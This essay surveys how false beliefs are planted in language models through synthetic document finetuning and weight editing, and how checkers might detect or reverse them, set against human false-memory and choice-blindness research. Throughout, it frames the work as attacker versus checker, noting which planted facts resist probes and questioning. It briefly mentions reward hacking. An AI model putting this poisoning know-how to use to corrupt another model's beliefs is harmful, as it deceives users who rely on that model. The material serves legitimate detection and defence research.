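The cake belief shows how far a planted fact can spread. In its universe context, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Slocum and colleagues had the trained model write the smart-oven code. They also asked it about direct consequences of the fact without mentioning the fact itself, such as the heat safety rules a commercial bakery needs.

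The questions most distant from the false fact required Fermi estimates, rough calculations built from a chain of guesses. To estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, a model has to guess how long an oven lasts, which depends on how hot bakers run it. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the SDF model used the false temperature in this estimate.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer better fitted the planted fact or the true one. Prompting and SDF both did well on practical tasks like the oven code, except with egregious facts. Both also affected answers about consequences and Fermi estimates, while AlphaEdit largely failed on all three kinds of question. In some cases the planted belief affected reasoning on distant topics, as when a model with the false law of gravity used it to estimate the chance of finding planets around other stars.

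SDF beliefs also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. The edits that Qin and colleagues tested hardly transferred between languages. The variety of the documents seems to make a belief spread. When the researchers trained models only on paraphrases of the universe context, the models answered direct questions about as well as before but did much worse on distantly related ones.

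These results don't show that SDF removes every contradiction, because the judge recorded only which fact an answer supported. For Fermi estimates, it classed an answer as ambiguous if it used neither fact, and the researchers left ambiguous answers out of the score. Suppose 40 of 100 estimates used the planted 450°F, 10 used 350°F and 50 mentioned no temperature. The score would be 80%, even though the model used the planted fact less than half the time. A model that never uses its planted belief has a gap like Tom's when he can't name his brother, and this score doesn't count such gaps.

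Some beliefs that depend on an edited fact should also change only in degree. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 might become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. A judge that chooses between two facts can't measure whether this confidence has risen by the right amount.

Training may also have less influence on questions that are less closely related to the training material. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found this pattern in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations, though the training still affected other tasks. The experiment concerned political opinions, but it suggests that a checker should ask about distant consequences as well as close ones.

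### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues next tried to make the models give up their planted beliefs. In one test, they told the model it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF models' belief in the false fact fell only slightly, while models that had received it in a prompt often went back to the truth.

The real Kansas amendment failed, with 59% of voters against it. After the warning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both gave the true result.

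In another test, the model had to find the error in a passage that supported its planted belief. SDF models usually missed the error unless the planted fact was egregiously false. The Kansas model gave a confused objection about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the planted belief for four turns, pointing out contradictions. SDF models mostly kept their beliefs and often tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the universe context. But some of Claude's objections were weak. In the Kansas debate, it argued that such a narrow victory could hardly have brought a ban into force at once. A narrow victory is enough to pass a ban, and the universe context had given the model rural turnout figures and campaign strategy to explain the win. Neither model mentions the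 real result in the published exchange.

A further test challenged the models with outside facts that contradicted the planted belief. The models still kept the belief, often replying that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and vaguely trying to hold on to both claims. So SDF does leave contradictions, but pointing them out doesn't usually make the model drop the belief. This is a worse problem for a mind checking itself than for an outsider, who can notice the conflict even if the model accepts both claims.

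Contradictions also appeared between tasks. The model with the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage about it. A checker who suspects that beliefs about a subject have been edited could ask the model a question about it, then ask it to find errors in its own answer. The researchers found that this greatly reduced belief in egregious facts but had less effect on plausible ones. It sometimes worked better when they told the model that another model had written the answer.

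Detailed evidence worked better than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true account, belief in the planted fact fell substantially. But for most kinds of fact, a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the original model, which had started with the correct belief. A change of answer after reading a web page is therefore little evidence that the earlier belief was planted.

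### Does more thinking help?

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find a contradiction. To test this, Slocum and colleagues planted six facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They asked the model to look for contradictions between these facts and its other knowledge, and lengthened its reasoning in four ways, including asking for up to 30 steps and setting an exact length.

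None of these methods consistently weakened the planted beliefs. In one example, the model considered both temperatures for baking a cake and acknowledged that 350°F was common advice, but still chose the planted answer, 450°F.

The model rarely reconsidered in this way, changing sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the false fact was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was more plausible. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question what they firmly believe. They tested reasoning only up to about 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model just repeated itself, so a model trained to examine its own beliefs at length might do better.

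### What probes can see

Even if a model always answers as though the planted fact were true, its activations might show a difference. Slocum and colleagues looked for one with probes that compute

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that true statements score high and false ones low. A standard probe was trained on 200 statements about ordinary subjects, such as whether a named airline is a company, and then tested on planted facts. A planted belief passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false.

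Most facts planted with SDF passed the probe, but the egregious ones did not. Many facts supplied in a prompt also passed, although the prompted models often gave them up when challenged. Passing the probe therefore doesn't show that a belief will last. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that prompts sometimes seem to change what a model believes, and the probe may have detected such a change.

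The researchers then designed a stricter test called adversarial probing. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they planted nothing. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The training data therefore always included many planted falsehoods, but never the one being tested. If the probe still failed on a falsehood, no single direction in the activations seemed to separate that falsehood from truths in general.

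This probe detected most of the planted falsehoods. It missed all those dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five plausible events dated before it. Missing the later events is unsurprising, because the model had never learned what really happened. Missing the three earlier ones is more worrying, because the training data contained information against them.

The researchers included true planted facts so that the probe couldn't just recognise anything learned from synthetic documents. When they left these facts out, the probe detected more of the events from before the cutoff, although two still often passed as true. The later events all still passed. SDF itself therefore leaves a detectable trace on some beliefs, whether or not the model doubts them.

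A difference in activations doesn't have to mean disbelief. You can remember reading something in a tabloid and still believe it. To find out what the adversarial probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more recognisable features. Some features concerned conspiracy theories and other false claims, as we might expect if the model represented the planted facts as false. But others concerned whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

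This probe would also be hard for a checker to build, because it must be trained on facts already labelled as planted or genuine. A checker with a copy of the suspect model could plant more facts in it to create labelled examples, but would have to guess how the attacker planted the original fact.

### Belief or role-play?

Another feature the probe relied on was active for hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. Perhaps the model represents some planted facts as part of a story and responds accordingly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly suggests that models told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions in a fictional setting.

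As a remedy, the paper proposes observing how behaviour changes in closely related situations. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second, simpler explanation becomes more likely.

Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence on simple questions but did poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. They also created situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did.

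Unlike ordinary SDF, instructing the model in every training conversation to act as though the false fact were true produced a belief that disappeared once the researchers removed the instruction. Merely labelling the documents as false weakened only the egregious beliefs. Slocum and colleagues think the pretending model learned the falsehood as part of a role, so its usual beliefs didn't change.

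These tests make it unlikely that the model is only role-playing belief in the more plausible planted facts. They can't rule out a role that the model never drops, but the difference between such a role and a real belief would hardly matter to a victim. Under Flew's test, belief depends only on what someone is disposed to do, so a model that always acts on a false belief has that belief.

### Do stronger models resist?

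Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones, though a more capable model might be expected to notice more contradictions. The method worked especially well on the GPT-4.1 family, the most capable models they tested, and best on the largest of these. For this family, they had to use synthetic conversations instead of documents. Teaching a model about SDF beforehand, with 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about it, made no difference.

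Later work partly supports these results. Sutradhar and Roger planted 25 facts by SDF, each in a separate model, and found that the planted facts withstood pushback better than facts supplied through their trained prompt tag.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is less encouraging for an attacker. Models that learn reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score a task instead of doing it properly, can become harmful in other ways. The experiment tried to prevent this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find the flaws. The planted belief did not prevent the harm. A belief about which behaviour is acceptable is closer to a value than a belief about ovens is, so the failure may not carry over to ordinary facts. But it suggests that a planted belief can affect a model's later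 learning less than the model's answers would lead us to expect.

This experiment used the same 70-billion-parameter model as the main tests by Slocum and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026 would resist SDF. A more capable model could be better at finding contradictions, but also at explaining them away.

### Which false beliefs still show?

Egregious false beliefs are the easiest to detect by questioning. A model can still assert them in ordinary conversation, and one false claim about programming comments appeared in 80% of answers to open questions. But the model often rejects such a claim when asked to criticise it, or when shown the true and false accounts side by side. Models usually maintain subtle falsehoods under the same questioning, though the adversarial probe can still distinguish them from the truth. False beliefs about plausible events are the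 hardest to detect, and a false election result or drug trial will often be more useful to an attacker than a false law of gravity.

Some planted beliefs can be noticed because the model mentions them too often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the disease ALS. When they asked how American regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model brought up Relyvrio and its supposed trial results. Mixing in ordinary web pages during training and adding a special tag to each document greatly reduced such mentions, but the model still raised the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Someone checking for edits could look for these extra mentions even if the model never contradicted itself.

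An attacker can partly predict which beliefs will hold. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model gave each false answer when choosing between it and the true one. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the 24 beliefs took hold. The model's ratings of how plausible each false fact was predicted success only weakly.

Plausibility therefore depends on what a particular mind already knows. Having a brother in Cleveland is ordinary, but Tom would think he almost certainly doesn't have one, because he remembers growing up as an only child. If people resemble language models in this respect, it would be hard to securely plant the belief that he has a brother there, and much easier to give him a false memory of what a colleague told him over lunch last Tuesday.

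## Does a mind question a planted belief or build support for it?

Psychologists have been planting false memories in people since the 1990s, using little more than conversation. Their experiments show how people respond once a false memory begins to form. Tom might examine the idea that he has a brother and reject it, or, like the patient in Big Think's version of the story, he might make up details about the brother and so do some of the attacker's repairs himself.

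### Lost in the shopping mall

Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell ran the best-known of these experiments in 1995. They gave 24 adults short written accounts of four events from their childhood. An older relative had supplied three, and the researchers had made up the other, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five, cried, and met an elderly woman who helped. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then talked about it in two interviews. Six of the 24 reported a memory of getting lost.

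Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people. They had excluded 63 others whose relatives thought they might really have got lost as children. The researchers built each false story from details of the family's real shopping trips, such as which shop they used and who went along. Some memory of the false event was reported by 15% of participants in their first written answers, 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. The researchers classed only 8% as having full memories by then, and the other 27% as having partial ones.

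The rise probably came from the participants' own efforts. Interviewers encouraged them to keep thinking and to speculate. One participant remembered nothing in the first interview, but in the second described running down some stairs into a clothes shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. The researchers' story normally mentioned only an elderly lady. The participant thought it was weird to remember the skirt, but didn't take this as a reason to doubt the memory.

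An experiment by Ira Hyman and Joel Pentland shows the effect of imagination more directly. The false event was spilling a punchbowl at a wedding. Of the students who only had to think about it, 12% reported some recollection, compared with 36% of those who had to imagine it, according to a review by Brewin and Andrews (2017), *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*.

So a checker who asked what the old woman looked like would have got an answer, whereas Dennett's friend in the bar got none. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts from the transcripts to 1,006 people acting as jurors, without warning them that any of the events might be false. The jurors judged that the false event had really happened 70% of the time when the participant claimed to remember it, and 58% of the time when the participant neither remembered it nor believed in it.

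### How many of these were memories?

Psychologists disagree about the 35% figure. When Murphy and colleagues asked participants whether they remembered getting lost, 14% said yes. Another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened.

Andrews and Brewin (2024), in *Lost in the Mall?*, reexamined the transcripts and counted how many of six core details each person recalled. People the original team had classified as having a false memory explicitly recalled 1.47 of the six on average. A fifth of those with "full" memories, and 58% of those with partial ones, didn't recall being lost at all. About half gave accounts that might have come from a real event, such as getting lost in a different shop. Andrews and Brewin excluded such cases and counted a memory as false only if the participant recalled enough core details and claimed to remember the event. They found a false memory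 rate of 4%.

Kimberley Wade and colleagues rejected that figure in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). People reconstruct memories each time they recall them, so we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real ones. Excluding every account that contains a real piece would therefore miss many false memories. They also argued that even a low rate can matter in practice.

Neither count is very reliable. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point out that the coders who classified the transcripts often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Murphy's coders scored 0.60, and Andrews and Brewin's scored as low as 0.49.

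An attacker cares less about the definition than about what the victim goes on to do. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, cite strong evidence that people's behaviour depends more on whether they believe an event happened than on whether they remember it. By that standard, the false story succeeded with two-thirds of the Irish participants. If victims build a false memory largely from real shops, stairs and trips with their mothers, most of its details will be true and will therefore fit with everything else they know.

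But these people had good reasons to believe the story. It seemed to come from an older relative, and it was presented with three true ones. Few people remember being five well enough to rule out a single upsetting afternoon in a shop, so the story had little to contradict. The experiment mainly shows people filling a gap in memory, and it provides less evidence about whether they would overlook a contradiction.

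Fewer people accept a suggested event when it does conflict with what they know about their lives. In an experiment by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, listed by Brewin and Andrews, three of 20 teenagers and young adults (15%) developed a false memory of getting lost in a mall, and none developed one of receiving an enema. In a larger study by the same group, with 51 students, 22% accepted a plausible religious event and 6% an implausible one. Similarly, egregious facts were the hardest to plant securely through synthetic document finetuning.

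### Defending a choice they never made

People face a real contradiction in experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped the outcome of your choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. After each choice, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

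Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70% were still undetected by the end of the experiment. Some of the reasons people gave described features that only the rejected face had, so these could not have been their reasons for choosing. Other reasons described the face they had picked, even though they were holding a picture of someone else.

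Listening for hesitation or vagueness may not reveal that someone is defending a swapped choice. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between explanations of swapped and genuine choices in certainty, emotion, specific detail or complexity. Explaining a planted choice may also help create a real preference for it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) says earlier studies had found that people liked the swapped-in option more immediately afterwards than they had before, so if asked to choose again, they might honestly prefer it.

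Hall, Johansson and colleagues later reported reversing people's moral attitudes moments after they had stated them, and shifting their political attitudes and voting intentions, even though moral and political opinions have many more connections to a person's other beliefs than a preference between two strangers' faces does. So having many connected beliefs doesn't guarantee that a person will consult them.

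*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting the original choice is not enough to explain why people miss a swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) measured people's pupils as well as their behaviour and found signs that they detect some swaps without reporting them. If that is right, the reported rates of undetected swaps are too high, and some people notice a mismatch but don't act on it. They would still defend the wrong choice, but an outside observer with the right instruments might see that they had noticed.

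### A false fear in a mouse

Suggestion depends on the victim's cooperation, but an attacker with write access to a mind could change its memories directly. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues did something similar to mice in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013). They gave the mice a gene that makes recently active brain cells respond to light, and used a drug in the food to control when this labelling happened. Each mouse explored a box, A, while labelling was on. This labelled the cells that were active there in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to remember events.

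The next day, the researchers put the mouse in a different box, B, and gave it electric shocks while shining light on the cells marked in A. When they later returned the mouse to A, where it had never received a shock, it froze in fear, but it didn't freeze in a third box. Mice without the light-sensitive protein went through the same training but showed no such fear of A. The first comparison involved eight mice with the protein and six without it, and further groups gave the same result. In another test, mice avoided a chamber that the researchers had linked to shocks in this way.

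Mice that had received the light were also less afraid of box B, where the shocks had really happened, perhaps because the artificial memory of A competed with the real memory of B. The method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where about 30% of the cells active in one box were also active in another, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that CA1 relies more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active.

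The researchers attached fear to the mouse's genuine memory of box A without composing any new content, so the experiment doesn't show that scientists can implant a belief as rich as "I have a brother in Cleveland." Freezing shows that the mouse was afraid, but not that it remembered a shock in that box. The fear also didn't contradict anything the mouse knew, since a box that was safe on Monday may be dangerous by Wednesday. Later research is narrow too. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, notes that the field's main principles come almost entirely from studies of unpleasant memories. No experiment of this kind has tested what happens to the many other beliefs that depend on a rich one.

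### Labelled false, learned as true

Language models are a more extreme case of leaving a claim unexamined, because training can plant a claim in them even when the training text repeatedly warns that it is false. Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues described this effect in May 2026 and called it Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

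They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Chinese model, on each claim. They then asked each copy 50 questions, including some meant to detect whether it was only repeating the claim.

| What the model received | How often it answered as if the claim were true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on plain false documents | 92.4% |
| Training on documents labelled as false | 88.6% |
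| The labelled documents in its prompt, without training | 15.3% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true account | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that denied the claim in the same sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

Warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model. In the smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to over 97% even when the labels described the claims as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true.

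The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. Training didn't use this ability. It adjusts the weights to make the words of each document more likely, with no separate step for judging whether the document should be believed.

A model can learn to predict both the story and the warning while continuing to deny the claim. Mayne and colleagues showed this with the smaller Qwen model and a claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015. Alongside the labelled documents, they trained the model on 150 questions about the claim, paired with the original model's answers, none of which affirmed it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as before and continued to deny the eruption. When they removed the questions and kept training on the documents, belief in the eruption quickly rose. Training seems to favour solutions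 in which the claim is true, but the researchers don't yet know why.

Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", largely solved the problem. Even the 7% in the table may not reflect belief. It came from documents stating that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is not a dentist. In conversation, the trained model denied that he was a dentist, but it sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank, apparently because it had seen the name and the word together so often.

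An attacker has no reason to label a lie as false, but these results still matter because they show how little checking happens when a model learns. If a model can come to believe a claim despite a warning in the next sentence, we shouldn't expect training to compare that claim with what the model learned much earlier. The results also complicate defence, since a developer who trains a model on known falsehoods, each with a warning attached, could end up planting them.

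Negation Neglect may depend on concentrated training. Models do learn that Harry Potter is fictional, probably because many other documents describe him that way. They also show some sign of resisting very implausible claims. In an informal trial, a researcher trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of a film. The researcher later suspected that the training had been too weak, so stronger training might have implanted the belief.

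### Three ways in

People, mice and language models can all take in something false without thoroughly checking it against what they have already learned, but for different reasons. The participants in the mall studies received evidence and weighed it, if not very carefully. The mice received no evidence about box A. A language model in training doesn't weigh a document before the document changes it. A result from one of these cases therefore only weakly supports a prediction about another.

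An attacker could lie to an emulated person, as to anyone else, or rewrite its connection strengths, which would be closer to what Ramirez and colleagues did. Once the new memory was in place, the emulation would think about it with a human mind and might add details of its own, like the navy skirt. Nobody has shown that language models do this to the same extent. When models trained on synthetic documents argued for their planted beliefs, the details they cited often came from the attacker's story.

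### When people do find the lie

At the end of the Irish study, interviewers told participants that one of the four stories was fake and asked which, and 85% chose correctly. This was similar to the 79% in the original experiment, and guessing would have produced 25%. Since only 15% got it wrong, more than half of the people with a coded false memory must have identified the fake. But they knew that exactly one story was fake, and many of the true ones were family favourites that they could easily rule out. As in the calculations about flagged beliefs, having only a few candidates made checking much easier.

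The people who found the fake may have noticed that it felt less real than their other memories, rather than that it contradicted them. According to the psychological theory of source monitoring, people judge a doubtful memory by whether it is consistent with their past and whether it feels like a real memory, with plenty of detail that comes easily to mind. People who had a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for their true memories. An attacker who could write directly into a mind might be able to make a planted memory as vivid as a true one.

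People can also get better at spotting false memories without being told which ones are false. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021), in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, planted plausible childhood events in 52 people, with help from their parents. After three interviews, 56% had false memories if the suggestion was heavy, compared with 27% if it was mild. The researchers then explained that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story, and that people rebuild memories when they recall them. The rates fell to about 25% and 15%. True memories were less affected. This matters because advice that made people doubt everything wouldn't help them detect tampering.

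The advice worked better on memories than on beliefs. Greene and colleagues note that about 60% of the heavy-suggestion group still believed the event had happened. A year later, after a full debriefing, only 5% of participants still had a false memory, though roughly a quarter either remembered the event or believed it had happened.

When people are told outright which event is false, their belief in it can fade faster than their memory of it. Greene and colleagues followed up the Irish participants and found that belief dropped sharply right after the debriefing, when only eight people still believed. Thirteen still reported remembering the event, down from 17, and nine of those thirteen no longer believed it had happened. Three days later, six of the 101 who replied still remembered it. The psychologist Jean Piaget also kept a memory he no longer believed. He could still picture his nanny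 fighting off a kidnapper long after he found out that she had invented the attack.

Some of the eight who still believed the story defended it much as Tom might defend his brother. Four decided that their relative must be mistaken, and another said that getting lost was "the type of thing that would have happened". They could be right, since a few participants may really have got lost without their relatives remembering, but the same replies would protect a planted belief just as well.

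People who doubt a memory on their own usually do so because someone contradicts them, the event starts to seem implausible, or they find evidence against it. *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* (Burnell, Nash and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who vividly remembered a piece of metal flying into his eye during home renovations, and doctors telling him they couldn't remove it. Years later, a doctor examined the eye and found no metal. The man concluded that the accident had never happened, though he could just as easily have decided that the metal had come out by itself.

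## Does the old belief survive beneath the new one?

An edit that makes a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may have erased the old belief that it is in Paris, or may only have stopped the model from giving that answer. If the old belief is still there, the model holds two contradictory beliefs, and a checker may be able to elicit the old one and tell which of the two was planted.

The edited GPT-J still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris when prompted about Paris. This doesn't show whether the edit erased the old belief, because ROME had changed only the link from the tower to its location. To find out, researchers have to look for the old answer to the question whose answer the attacker changed.

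### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tried to recover old answers by switching off part of the edited weights. They used a mask K, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix Ŵ. Multiplying the two entry by entry,

Ŵ ⊙ K

keeps every weight that meets a one and sets the others to zero.

They began with 3,000 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model. An edit might, for example, change the model's answer about what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They then trained a single mask on all the copies at once. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the planted one, removed few weights, and kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model. They tested the mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits together in one model, trained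 a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 different edits.

| Edit | Weights removed from the layer | Original answer beats planted one | Top answer matches unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
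| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The last column is a stricter test than the third, which is fairly weak because the original answer can rank above the planted one while some other word ranks above both.

The old answers must have come from what remained in the edited model, because the mask could not have supplied them. It is a pattern of deletions learned from other facts, so it contains nothing about what Marie Curie discovered unless she was in the training set. The ROME mask also restored the original preference on ten kinds of fact absent from its training, in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama.

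The mask did not work on some edits. On Llama, MEMIT slightly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, and the mask worsened them further. Building a mask also requires thousands of example edits and an unedited copy of the model. A checker who had that copy could simply compare the two files, so the mask is more useful as evidence about how edits work than as a detector.

### Why the old answer stops coming out

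Holmov and colleagues measured how much each attention step and each feed-forward step contributed to the final answer, to see what the mask was removing. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution about 35 times larger than normal. Attention steps in later layers then carried this oversized signal forward, which put the planted answer far ahead. The unedited model gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5%, whereas the edited model gave the planted ones 87%.

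The later feed-forward steps behaved much the same for original and planted facts. Holmov and colleagues take this as a sign that those steps were still processing the old knowledge. The surge in attention came later in Llama than in the other model, around layers 19 to 21, and the mask removed it in both. They call this surge overattention and conclude that edits work by overriding the old fact.

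They also tried to make new ROME edits with the mask already in place, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They describe the masked weights as necessary for editing, but "important" would be more accurate, since some edits still succeeded without them.

Overattention would help explain why edits fail to spread. Suppose someone asks an edited model which river runs near the Eiffel Tower. The edit produces a strong signal for "Rome" at the tower's name, but it hasn't changed the stored link between the tower and the Seine, and it provides no signal for "Tiber". The model may answer "Seine" from the old link. Or the signal for "Rome" may be so strong that the model answers "Rome", much as the models that Qin and colleagues edited gave "Syria" as Leonardo DiCaprio's language.

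This is an inference from how the edits work, since Holmov and colleagues did not measure dependent facts. It can't be the whole explanation, because unedited models also often fail to connect facts they can recall separately.

### Bringing the old answer back with words

A checker may be able to recover the old answer by prompting alone. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited a model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. The model gave the new answer when asked directly, but went back to Biden when the text "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the same prompt. They call an edit superficial if it works on a plain prompt but fails in this way.

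They tried three kinds of introductory text: a question like the one about Biden, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. With the Wikipedia summary, Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME, 53% after MEMIT and 73% after AlphaEdit. With the question, the figures were 38%, 37% and 35%.

Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which the old answer had already come back after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these percentages are not rates for edits in general. They did not use AlphaEdit to select the cases, yet it had the highest rate with the Wikipedia summary, so an edit that disturbs little else in the model can still be superficial.

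The introductory text also mentions the old answer, so the model may repeat it just because it has recently read it. Suppose a checker suspects that someone has edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model answers "Paris" after reading a paragraph about Paris, the checker should also try a paragraph about Madrid. If only the Paris paragraph changes the answer, the model probably still has some link between the tower and Paris. This test requires only the ability to ask the model questions, but the checker must already suspect a particular fact and guess the old answer.

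Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to certain attention heads, the separate units within an attention step that fetch information from earlier tokens. Some heads in later layers carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. Across three models and two editing methods, switching off the most active of these heads lowered the old answer's average probability by 16 to 25 percentage points and raised the planted answer's by 3 to 14 points. The heads clearly contribute to the effect, but they may have been copying the old answer from the introductory text instead of recalling it.

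Later attention carries the planted answer in one study and the old answer in the other. Xie and colleagues also found that the introductory text weakened the planted answer at the subject's name. Later attention may therefore pass on whichever signal is stronger, and the surrounding text can change which one that is. If so, an edited model would be a little like David Lewis with his street and railway, guided by one belief on some occasions and a conflicting one on others.

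### Sorting edited facts from unedited ones

If edits produce unusually strong signals, a checker might detect them without recovering the old answer. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to do this in *Has this Fact been Edited?* For each fact on a list, they gave the model a reworded prompt and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, along with the 1,000 highest next-word probabilities. The classifier, which combines many small decision trees, used these to label the fact as edited or unedited. They trained it on 63 facts of each kind.

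They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that really are edited with the share of edited facts that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and here guessing would score about 50%. Over two models and two sets of facts, the scores were:

| Editing method | F1 |
|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% |
| MEND | 54–81% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% |

ROME sharply raises the model's confidence in the edited fact alone. MEND and MALMEN, two methods of the same kind, leave fainter traces than ROME. MEND raises confidence in unedited facts as well as edited ones, and MALMEN raises it only slightly for edited facts.

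Even at its best, the classifier would raise many false alarms in a search of a whole mind. In its strongest test, on ROME edits to GPT-J, it caught 97.4% of the edited facts, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged had been edited. If half the test facts were edited, as the chance-level scores suggest, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At those rates, among a million beliefs of which 100 are edited, it would flag 97 edited beliefs and about 13,800 unedited ones. Only 0.7% of the flagged beliefs would be edited, about the same as for the contradiction test with a threshold of four, so the classifier too works best on a short list of beliefs already under suspicion.

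The checker must supply that list, know which editing method the attacker used, and be able to read the model's activations or output probabilities. The checker also needs labelled examples, but can make them by editing a related model. A classifier trained on edits to the original GPT-2 XL scored 95% on ROME edits to a version further trained to follow instructions, almost as high as on the original. This is useful because further training changes so many weights that a planted fact would not stand out in a comparison of the two models' files.

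The classifier also did reasonably well on ROME edits when it was trained on one set of facts and tested on another, scoring between 83% and 91%. On MALMEN edits, it scored between 7% and 64%.

### Reading the edit from the weights

A checker with no list of suspect facts can try to read the planted answer directly from the weights. The same group developed a method for this called EditScope (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*). They gave a model the same five meaningless tokens each time, swapped in one edited matrix after another, and trained some of the model's other weights until it responded to each matrix with the word that the edit had planted.

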